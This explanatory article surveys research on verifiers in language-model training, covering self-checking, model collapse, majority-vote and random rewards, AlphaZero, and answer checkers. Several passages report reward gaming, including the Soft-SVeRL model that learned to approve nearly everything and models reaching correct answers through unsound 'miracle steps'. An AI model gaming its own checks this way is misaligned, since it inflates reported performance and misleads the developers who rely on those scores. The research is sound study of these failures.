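Song and colleagues expected models to be no better at checking trivia answers than at producing them, reasoning that a model either learned a fact in pre-training or didn't. Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, and checking their own answers changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, but the gap usually closed with more exposure to the fact. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

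Larger commercial models show a similar pattern on real facts. When Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they gave it a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones.

These results don't necessarily contradict Song's. The researchers supplied the false scores, while in Song's test the wrong answers were the model's own. A model that believes the capital of Australia is Sydney will tend to give that answer and then approve it. A model may therefore be good at checking other people's facts without being able to produce better training data for itself, though Davidson and colleagues didn't test self-training.

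Such a verifier can also fail after an update. In the updating experiment, the team retrained the models on a new answer to an old question, and the models then gave the new answer but accepted both as correct. The training text never stated that the old answer was now wrong.

In software testing, producing can be easier than checking. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a study in which language models were better at writing test oracles, the statements of what a program should output, than at identifying which oracles were correct. The paper's own experiments concern a different difficulty. In them, models judged a given solution more reliably than they listed all the acceptable ones. This limits the use of models to write answer keys, because writing a key is a generation task.

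### How a learned verifier helps without adding information

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a learned verifier, called a reward model, trained on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. A developer could instead train the generator directly on those pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why training a reward model first usually works better.

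By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't add information about its source. The reward model learns only from the preference pairs, and it supplies the scores for the generator's fresh attempts, so those attempts contain no new human judgements. On this view, training the generator through a reward model can lose information about human preferences but can't add any.

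Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then optimizing a generator against it yields the same generator as training directly. Any generator implies a scoring rule, because the probability it assigns to an answer can serve as that answer's score. The result holds if the reward model can represent exactly the scoring rules that generators imply and training always finds the best fit.

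In practice, the two routes gave different results. The team trained models to summarize text, using the same data, starting model and training algorithm for both. For the longer route, the generator wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the generator trained on the best and worst as a new preference pair. The longer route's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed roughly constant as the team varied the amount of preference data.

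Their explanation is that a good verifier is often simpler than a good generator, and a neural network can learn a simple rule from fewer examples. In their maze example, a learner can judge a route by knowing only that it should reach the exit without crossing a wall, but needs examples of the right turn at every junction to produce a route by imitation. Once the learner has a simple verifier, reinforcement learning can be limited to generators that score well on it, instead of every generator that might fit the preference data.

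This is consistent with the inequality, which limits how much information the data contain but not how well a learner uses a limited sample. The detour in effect assumes that a fairly simple rule explains people's preferences. If the assumption is right, it rules out many generators that fit the sample by accident.

Several findings support this account over the alternatives. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the results, though more fresh attempts should have helped if they simply made training easier. The advantage also remained when the preference data came from a much narrower source. Reward models much smaller than the generator identified good summaries about as well as reward models of the same size as the generator, which suggests that judging a summary is easier than writing one.

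The team also predicted that the advantage would vanish if verifying were no simpler than generating. To test this, they first cut the summaries to two words, which makes generating about as simple as verifying, and the longer route gained only about one percentage point. They then scored full summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary, and the longer route gained nothing. To predict that score, a verifier needs the reference text, and a model that has the text could just copy it.

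The two predictions are the best evidence for the theory, since the rival explanations don't obviously imply them. The evidence is still narrow, because it comes from summarization with one family of fairly small models. A two-word summary may also leave any method less room for improvement. Swamy and colleagues describe the theory only as the one they found least evidence against.

### Why imitation scales worse

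Models can also learn without a verifier by imitating correct solutions. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares how this approach and methods that learn from scores improve as models get more tokens to work with.

In one theoretical analysis, a model earns one point for every token left in its budget after it reaches a correct solution, so it benefits from solving more problems and from solving them sooner. With a budget of H tokens per problem and n training examples, imitation can provably fall short of the best model close to the starting point by an amount proportional to H/√n. A simple method that trains a verifier on scored attempts provably falls short by at most an amount proportional to H/n.

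If H and n are both 10,000, and we ignore the constants, the shortfall is 100 with imitation and 1 with a verifier. If a developer increases the data in proportion to the token budget, the shortfall with imitation grows as √H, while the shortfall with a verifier stays about the same.

The result depends on two conditions. First, the starting model's correct solutions must vary a lot. For instance, some may go straight to the answer while others take long detours. An imitator then has to copy a mixture of good and mediocre habits from a limited number of examples. Second, the starting model must have a reasonable chance of producing attempts clearly better than its own average, so that scoring can identify them. Both conditions held for the Llama models the team examined.

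By this definition, fine-tuning on accepted attempts, as in STaR, counts as imitation. The verifier selects the data, but training then treats roundabout and direct solutions the same.

On competition mathematics, Setlur and colleagues compared imitation of search traces with best-of-N, in which a model writes several solutions and a trained verifier picks one. Best-of-N matched imitation with about an eighth of the tokens at test time, or with about a sixth of the training data. This is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, which the team tested only on a small artificial task because of the cost. Imitation did better on problems where the starting model's solutions were very similar to one another, partly because the trained verifier made mistakes.

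The theory also assumes that the expert being imitated stays close to the starting model, so it doesn't conflict with DeepSeek's success in training small models on a much stronger model's solutions.

### Why self-improvement levels off

Song's measurements show the gap closing over a few rounds, and Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, propose equations for how this happens. They let U_s stand for the model's average uncertainty about its own answers, and U_v for its uncertainty about the answers it selects after checking several. Lower values are better, and the gap is G = U_s − U_v. Both quantities fall at a rate that depends on the gap:

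dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is training time, and k and b are constants fitted to the data. The solver improves faster than the verifier, so α is larger than β. Subtracting one equation from the other gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b), which means that the gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k, where improvement stops. If G₀ is the initial gap, the solver's total improvement is:

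α/(α − β) × (G₀ − b/k)

For example, suppose α = 2, β = 1, the initial gap is 0.5 and b/k is 0.1. The solver's uncertainty falls by 0.8 and the verifier's by 0.4, leaving a gap of 0.1. The solver's drop exceeds the initial gap because the verifier also improves. A wider initial gap raises the limit on the model's improvement, and extra rounds only bring the model closer to that limit.

Over ten rounds of training on mathematics problems, Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model improved its accuracy on the harder of two problem sets from 30% to 45%. Exponential curves explained over 90% of the variation in its uncertainty during training. But many processes that level off look exponential, and Sun and colleagues chose the equations to match the behaviour instead of deriving them from how networks learn. The gap is also partly a result of how it is measured. Among the answers that pass the model's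 check, the method selects the one with the lowest uncertainty per token, so the selected answers would look better by this measure even if the check were useless.

According to the model, outside help should raise the ceiling only if it improves the verification, and its timing should hardly matter. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the selected answers with answers from the stronger DeepSeek-V3. On the harder problems, this raised final accuracy by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for a small Llama model, and adding the answers early rather than late changed the result by at most about two points. On easier problems, where DeepSeek-V3's answers were little or no better than the ones the models selected themselves, Phi-4-mini gained 0.1 points and the Llama model lost 0.8.

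The equations assume that the verifier keeps improving, which isn't guaranteed when one network does both jobs. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the model could earn more reward either by writing better answers or by judging them more leniently, and training didn't distinguish between them. The model came to approve almost everything, and its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 steps.

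Training the verifier separately for accuracy can let the generator improve further. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) does this with reference solutions. A model given the reference solution writes feedback on a flawed attempt, and the verifier learns to give similar feedback without the reference. Generators trained with this verifier's feedback kept improving past the point where standard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards levelled off. The improvement still depended on the reference solutions, which came from outside the model.

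## What an outside check adds to a model's own output

A model that checks its own work eventually stops improving. One that trains on its own output with no check can get worse, which researchers call model collapse.

### Model collapse

In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that the models got worse. The decline starts with sampling error. Suppose a phrase should appear in one sentence out of 1,000, and the next model trains on 1,000 sentences from the current one. There is a 37% chance that none contains the phrase, in which case the next model can't learn it and its successors can't recover it. Mistakes also accumulate, because each model learns its predecessor's errors and adds its own.

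Early remedies for model collapse kept human data in the training set. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, point out that most theoretical work on collapse assumed models train on unfiltered output, whereas developers usually filter the output first.

### How good the filter has to be

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of 5-by-5 matrices. The model produced good answers much more often than it could identify them. Its ordinary predictions were within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most likely was that close for only 19.2%.

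To find out how reliable a filter needs to be, they analysed a simple case in which data points come from two overlapping clouds (a Gaussian mixture) and a generator labels each point with the cloud it came from. The generator is wrong with probability p. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which is the same as:

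p < p\* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the labels that pass the verifier becomes perfectly accurate if p, the share of the generator's labels that are wrong, is below a threshold p\*. If p is above p\*, the classifier learns the exact opposite of the truth. Without filtering, correct and wrong labels are kept at the same rate, and p\* is 0.5. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones raises p\* to 0.75, so the classifier can learn correctly even from a generator that is wrong 70% of the time. The abrupt change at p\* depends on having unlimited data and only two possible labels, but p\* also predicted results fairly well in messier settings.

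In one test, Feng and colleagues trained new transformers on the eigenvalue model's predictions. Training on ten million unfiltered predictions, 50 times the original training set, produced a model worse than the eigenvalue model. Keeping only the correct predictions nearly doubled accuracy. The new model began to beat the eigenvalue model at a p\* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that keeps every correct prediction and about half of the wrong ones.

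They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2 on an eighth of a news-summary dataset and had it summarize all the articles. Training on the eighth of its summaries that best matched the human-written ones gave better results than training on the full human dataset. But this filter needed a human summary of every article, so it didn't save any human writing. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it as the filter gave results close to random selection. Keeping the summaries that Llama-2 itself found most predictable worked better, and the resulting model beat the one that wrote the summaries. Feng's group attributes that gain partly to the new articles, which brought in information from outside the model.

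### Where repeated filtering leads

Yi and colleagues studied the effect of an imperfect verifier over many rounds, using linear regression, which estimates the coefficients that relate inputs to an output. Their verifier has approximate values for the coefficients and accepts any data point close enough to what those values predict. Filtering makes the next estimate less noisy but pulls it towards the verifier's values. The first round therefore helps if the reduction in noise outweighs the verifier's bias.

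Over many rounds, the estimate converges to the value on which the verifier is centred. Suppose the true coefficient is 2.0 and the verifier is centred on 2.3. A model that starts at 2.6 improves until it reaches 2.3, but one that starts at 2.1 gets worse. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate converges but not the value it converges to. Yi's group also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. Its digits degraded badly without filtering, but with filtering they came to look about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

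Even a verifier that measures errors exactly can be too strict. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) added random noise to a model's predictions and had a verifier accept those within δ of the truth. With very little noise, the accepted answers come mostly from questions where the model was already nearly right, so training on them changes it little. With more noise, some answers land near the truth even where the model's own prediction is off, and training on those corrects it. If enough answers survive, the squared error inherited from the original model is roughly proportional to (δ/σ)⁴, where σ is the size of the noise. Halving δ then cuts that error to about a sixteenth, but it also leaves fewer examples to train on. When training updated only some of the model's coefficients, tightening the filter first reduced the total error and then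 increased it.

### The majority answer as a label

If there is no verifier, a developer can use the model's most common answer as the answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) sampled 64 answers to each test question and gave a reward of 1 to those that matched the most common one. The training used the test questions but not their correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and from 4.6% to 10.0% for a general-purpose Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

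At the start of the Qwen run, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers vary. Suppose the right answer is 42, and out of 100 attempts, 17 give 40, 8 give 42 and the other 75 are scattered among other wrong answers. The majority answer is 40, which is wrong, but the 75 scattered answers correctly get a reward of 0, so 75% of the rewards are right.

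The 92% figure is only partly reassuring, because in this example every attempt that earns a reward of 1 is wrong, and training makes the wrong answer, 40, more likely. The useful signal has to come mainly from problems where the majority is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates labels that are wrong because there were too few samples from labels that are wrong because the model favours a wrong answer, and extra samples correct only the first kind.

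Even so, the trained models did more than learn their original majority answers. On one set of competition problems, a small Qwen model's average accuracy after training was over 20 points higher than the accuracy of its majority answers before training. Getting better at some problems seems to have corrected the model's majority answers on others.

### Why it collapses at larger scale

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what majority rewards do to a single problem. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the previous model, the best response to the reward is to change p to:

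p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). A real training step achieves only part of this increase, but the odds keep rising with more steps. If each round doubles them, an answer that starts at 30% reaches 93% after five rounds, whether or not it is correct. The proof assumes that the majority answer stays the same, which is often realistic. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a similar reward for confidence, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

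On a set of about 17,000 problems, rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer at first worked as well as rewarding it for correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. He and colleagues tuned five kinds of self-generated reward, and training collapsed by about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Some failures were specific to one kind of reward. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition.

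With the same number of training steps, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. He et al. suspect that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to coupling between problems, where training on one also shifts the answers to others. Coupling can also help, which may explain why Zuo's small test sets worked so well.

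Average scores can hide the damage from majority-vote training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which pass@1 held steady or rose after such training, even though the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on only 0.7%.

### How much a little checking restores

A developer may not need to check every attempt a model makes. One method in Gupta and Joshi's survey checks only the majority answer to each problem and rewards it only if the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of it. One of the three models tested averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks with this method and 35.56 with true rewards.

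Another study obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random. A third study used a verifier whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Giving the answers it approved extra weight in the vote beat plain majority training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every answer it rejected made results worse.

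He's group also tested a model that checked its own arithmetic. The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, which is hard to do but easy to check. The model's verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as it began to exploit its own errors, but their accuracy then recovered, and the model's true score kept rising. The verdicts depended on a calculation with a definite result rather than on the model's confidence.

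### The random-reward puzzle

The strongest challenge to the need for a verifier is an experiment by Shao and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points. True rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so on this test knowing which answers were correct added only 7.7 points.

Random rewards carry no information about correctness, so the improvement must come from something else, which Shao's group suggested is GRPO's clipping rule. If the rule limits each change in a token's probability to 20% of its current value, a token at 5% can rise only to 6%, while a token at 90% can't reach its limit of 108%. The rule therefore restrains rare tokens more than common ones and strengthens patterns already common in the model's output. For this model, those include reasoning in a style that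 resembles computer code, which tends to help it with mathematics.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to contamination, meaning the model saw the test during pre-training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On new problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that seem to retrieve memorised answers. However, it treats any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what the paper is meant to show.

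*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds the clipping effect too small to explain the gains from random rewards, and reports gains in models other than Qwen. It points to model strength as the explanation instead. A strong model makes few wrong attempts, so random rewards reinforce few mistakes.

Newer experiments suggest that none of these explanations is complete. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorised. They also trained two versions of the open model OLMo-2 on identical attempts with identical random rewards. The earlier version came from the end of pre-training, and the later one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun adding more task-focused text. When the later version had written the attempts, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and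 the later version gained 13.7. Both saw the same accidentally rewarded mistakes, so the number of mistakes can't explain the difference.

Mao and colleagues think random rewards can draw out abilities a model has but doesn't reliably use. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The model may simply have learned a more reliable way to answer.

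Results from random rewards are also erratic. In another experiment with the later OLMo version, the average gain was 26.8 points, but four of the eight runs accounted for most of it. Across 12 versions from that stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain. A developer who wanted to keep only the best run would need an answer key to find it.

Correct rewards worked much more widely than random ones. The OLMo version from the end of pre-training gained 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones. In the original experiments, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the model's release.

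This weakens the evidence for other training methods too. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. A large gain by Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 or the 2024 AIME, including the one Zuo's group reported, is weak evidence that the reward works unless the researchers also tried random rewards or tested the model on newer problems.

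## Game results and answer keys

The simplest outside checks compare the result of an attempt with something fixed in advance, such as the rules that determine who won a game or an answer to a mathematics problem that somebody worked out earlier. Both checks take almost no compute, but a stored answer covers only one question, while the rules cover every position that can arise in the game.

### Learning Go from its rules

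In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games (DeepMind, 2017). An earlier version, AlphaGo, learned partly from expert moves and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how the new program started from random play and improved by playing against itself.

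Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, or that the search has rarely tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win, and the program includes that estimate in the average for every move along the line. Promising moves get more simulations, so each move's share of the simulations serves as its new probability.

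These probabilities are usually much better than the network's own. The fully trained program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The search therefore supplies better moves for the network to imitate, and the final result of the game corrects its estimates of who is winning. Training minimises this quantity for each position:

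(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + a penalty on large parameter values

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and v is the network's estimate of z. For each move a, πₐ is the probability from the search and pₐ is the probability from the network.

A training cycle has three parts, which run in parallel:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. The program stores each position with the search probabilities and the eventual winner.
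2. Training draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and saves a copy of the network after every 1,000 batches.
3. The new copy plays 400 games against the best network. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the generation of games.

A copy of exactly equal strength would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time.

In three days the program played 4.9 million games, or about 196 rounds of 25,000. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

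Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play, so accuracy at predicting expert moves was a poor guide to playing strength.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped the 400-game test and updated a single network continuously. They trained a separate copy for each game.

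| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 0.04 seconds |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 0.08 seconds |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 0.2 seconds |

For each run, 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated games, while 64 newer ones trained the network. In chess, that produced about 1,360 finished games a second. Almost all the computing power went into playing, and only a negligible share into applying the rules to finished games. The checking cost c in the earlier formula for the cost of a correct sample is therefore close to zero. After four hours, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program. The finished version played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72.

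### What makes games special

AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game, so during a search it could try a move, compute exactly which position would follow, and return to the original position at once. Few tasks outside games and mathematics allow this.

Even in Go, Silver's team had to choose the rules carefully. The usual human scoring methods give no definite result if play stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. The team therefore used Tromp-Taylor scoring, which a computer can apply in such cases, and ended any game that reached 722 moves.

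They also let the program resign games that it was clearly losing. This saved computing power, but it meant that the network's own estimate decided the results of those games instead of the rules. To measure the errors this caused, they played 10% of games to the end regardless. They set the threshold for resigning so that the program could have won fewer than 5% of the games it gave up.

Self-play also provides a well-matched opponent. Two copies of the same player each win about half the time, and a win-or-loss result carries the most information when both outcomes are equally likely. The opponent improves along with the player, so the game never becomes too easy. A fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't get harder as the model improves.

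In a game, winning is the whole task, so a chess program that wins with ugly moves has still done what its designers wanted. In mathematics, developers usually want sound reasoning as well as the correct answer, and a correct answer is only a sign that the reasoning was sound.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are strong evidence that an exact verifier that uses almost no compute can take a learner from random to superhuman play. They are much weaker evidence about other kinds of task. Silver and colleagues say the approach applies most directly to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole position.

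### How a program checks an answer

A simple program cannot use a set of rules to determine whether 42 is the solution to a word problem, so it needs an answer key. Gupta and Joshi divide the check into three steps: extracting the final answer, normalising it, and testing whether it is equivalent to the key.

Suppose the answer key contains 1/2 and the model ends its solution with "the probability is 0.50." The checker first finds the answer in the text. Developers usually make this easier by telling the model to box its answer with a command from LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. The checker then normalises the answer by removing characters such as spaces, currency signs and the final full stop. It can then compare the two answers as text, then as numbers within a small tolerance, and finally with algebra software, which can recognise that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x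 + 1.

Each step in checking an answer can go wrong. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that one popular checker dropped the exponent when it read a boxed a², and that another sometimes stalled. A third, Math-Verify, could still fail on problems with several answers.

### How often the check is wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the errors of three rule-based checkers on solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model. They used GPT-4o's judgements as the standard, after confirming that they agreed closely with human judgements. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts.

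| Checker | Precision, mathematics | Average recall, mathematics | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face (Math-Verify) | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

These checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the key had π/4. Another gave n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the key had the symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from n. Answers to science questions can also contain units and ordinary phrases, and *TinyV* (2025) identifies natural language in the answer or the key as the main cause of false negatives.

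Recall also fell as models got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the checkers misjudging answers to difficult problems that only the stronger models can solve. A checker that works well at the start of training may therefore reject more correct answers later.

False negatives increase the number of attempts needed to collect training data. If a model answers correctly with probability p and the checker accepts a share r of correct answers, the developer needs an average of 1/(p × r) attempts for each accepted correct answer, instead of 1/p. A recall (r) of 0.47 slightly more than doubles the number of attempts.

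The precision is high partly because the checker was tested on problems that the model often solves. Suppose half of all attempts are correct, recall is 0.9 and precision is 0.99. The checker then accepts about 0.9% of wrong answers. On a problem with a 2% solve rate, 1,000 attempts include 20 correct answers and 980 wrong ones. If the checker's error rates stay the same on hard problems, it accepts 18 of the correct answers and about 9 of the wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted answers are wrong.

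A checker's accuracy also depends heavily on how a developer configures it. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. Four configurations of common checkers, each scored only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle, accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of them. In Math-Verify's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a rejection.

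One of the four made a more worrying mistake. It treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%, so it accepted any answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000, if the key was at least 10,000, but not if the key was smaller.

Xin's figures don't measure how many correct model answers a checker rejects, because models don't produce all these rewrites equally often. About 2,000 of the reference answers were also artificial, and without them the range was 57.5% to 88.3%. The failures are still serious, because most are trivial to fix and a developer who looks only at average scores would miss them.

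A second checker can recover many of the correct answers that the first one rejects. Huang's team had a small language model, trained for checking, review everything that Math-Verify rejected. On the hardest of their four mathematics sets, recall rose from 0.88 to 0.98, and precision fell by less than one point. The drawback is that training may teach the generator to produce wrong answers that the second checker accepts.

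### Where answer keys come from

Competitions are a convenient source of problems because their organisers publish the answers and often design each problem to have a single short answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which removes most disputes about format and gives a random guesser a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A multiple-choice question with four options is just as easy to check, but a random guesser gets it right a quarter of the time.

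Textbooks and old exam papers cover more subjects, but many exercises have no published solution, and many solutions are explanations that a program can't compare with an attempt. Developers tend to keep the questions that suit their checkers. When Xin collected answers from three widely used mathematics datasets, only 0.1% used the notation for sets or intervals.

A developer can also start from the answer and build the problem backwards. For example, the developer can choose the solutions 3 and 7, multiply out (x − 3)(x − 7), and ask the model to solve x² − 10x + 21 = 0. A program can produce any number of such problems, each with a correct key, and can make them harder by choosing more or larger numbers. This method suits the arithmetic puzzles that He and colleagues used, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can create these puzzles by combining numbers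 at random and then hiding the steps. Variety is limited because somebody has to think of each type of problem, and a model can master one type without getting better at anything else.

Keys also contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as deliberately bad labels. Of these answers, 16.4% were actually correct, because the key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form.

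The supply of useful problems shrinks as a model improves. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding correct final answers took models from poor scores to near the maximum on the AIME and a similar contest within a year. Dropping problems that a model always solves saves compute but doesn't supply new ones. Harder problems take more skilled people to write and solve, so answer keys get more expensive as the model improves. The majority answer among the model's own attempts can substitute for a missing key, but only for a while.

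Many hard problems don't have a short answer. Shao's team collected 17,503 contest problems that require a proof, which can't be graded by comparing a number with an answer key.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The fraction 16/64 equals 1/4. A student who "cancels" the two sixes also gets 1/4, and an answer check gives the student full marks.

For *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) read a small model's solutions and found six ways in which flawed reasoning led to correct answers. Sometimes the model tested a rule on a few numbers and declared it true for all numbers. Sometimes it assumed that a triangle was equilateral and happened to be right. In what the team calls miracle steps, the working makes no progress and then the correct answer appears without justification.

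Many of the miracle steps probably come from memorized answers. When the team made the model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps. For problems with other kinds of flawed reasoning, the figure was 63%. The model may have seen some of these answers in pre-training, though the comparison doesn't prove it.

Larger models also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning in 2025. They were tested on 32 questions chosen because the small model had only ever solved them that way. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them through flawed reasoning, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them through flawed reasoning. These rates would be lower on ordinary questions.

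Correct answers reached through flawed reasoning can also inflate pass@k. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the small model reached the right answer on about 58% of the 2024 AIME problems, but Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that it had a sound solution to only 26.7%. Yue and colleagues had found valid reasoning for nearly all the hardest school problems their models solved, so how much pass@k is inflated seems to depend on the difficulty of the problems and the number of attempts.

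Rewarding only the final answer can still improve reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that it does so whenever sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound attempt gets the right answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. Measured against the average reward, the two kinds of attempt score:

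sound: (1 − s)(α − β)

flawed: −s(α − β)

Suppose 40% of attempts use sound reasoning (s = 0.4), and that sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9) and flawed ones 30% of the time (β = 0.3). The average reward is then 0.54. Sound attempts average 0.36 above that and flawed ones 0.24 below, so training favours sound reasoning even though a flawed attempt that happens to reach the right answer gets full credit.

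The argument depends on the difference between α and β. If a model has memorized the answer, flawed working leads to it almost as often as sound working does, so the preference for sound reasoning nearly disappears. An answer key is therefore least able to improve reasoning when the working contains miracle steps.

### Checking the steps

Developers can instead score the reasoning one step at a time. This penalises correct answers reached by faulty reasoning and, unlike a final result, shows where a failed attempt went wrong. But reliable scores for each step are hard to obtain. Paying people to label steps is slow, and the labels can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known collection, contain errors.

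*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, an automatic method that uses the answer key to score each step of a solution. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed after the third step but only 2 of 16 after the fourth, the fourth step probably contains a mistake. At 16 continuations per step, scoring a 20-step solution takes 320 continuations. The scores also depend on the final answer, so bad steps will get good scores if the model can guess or remember it.

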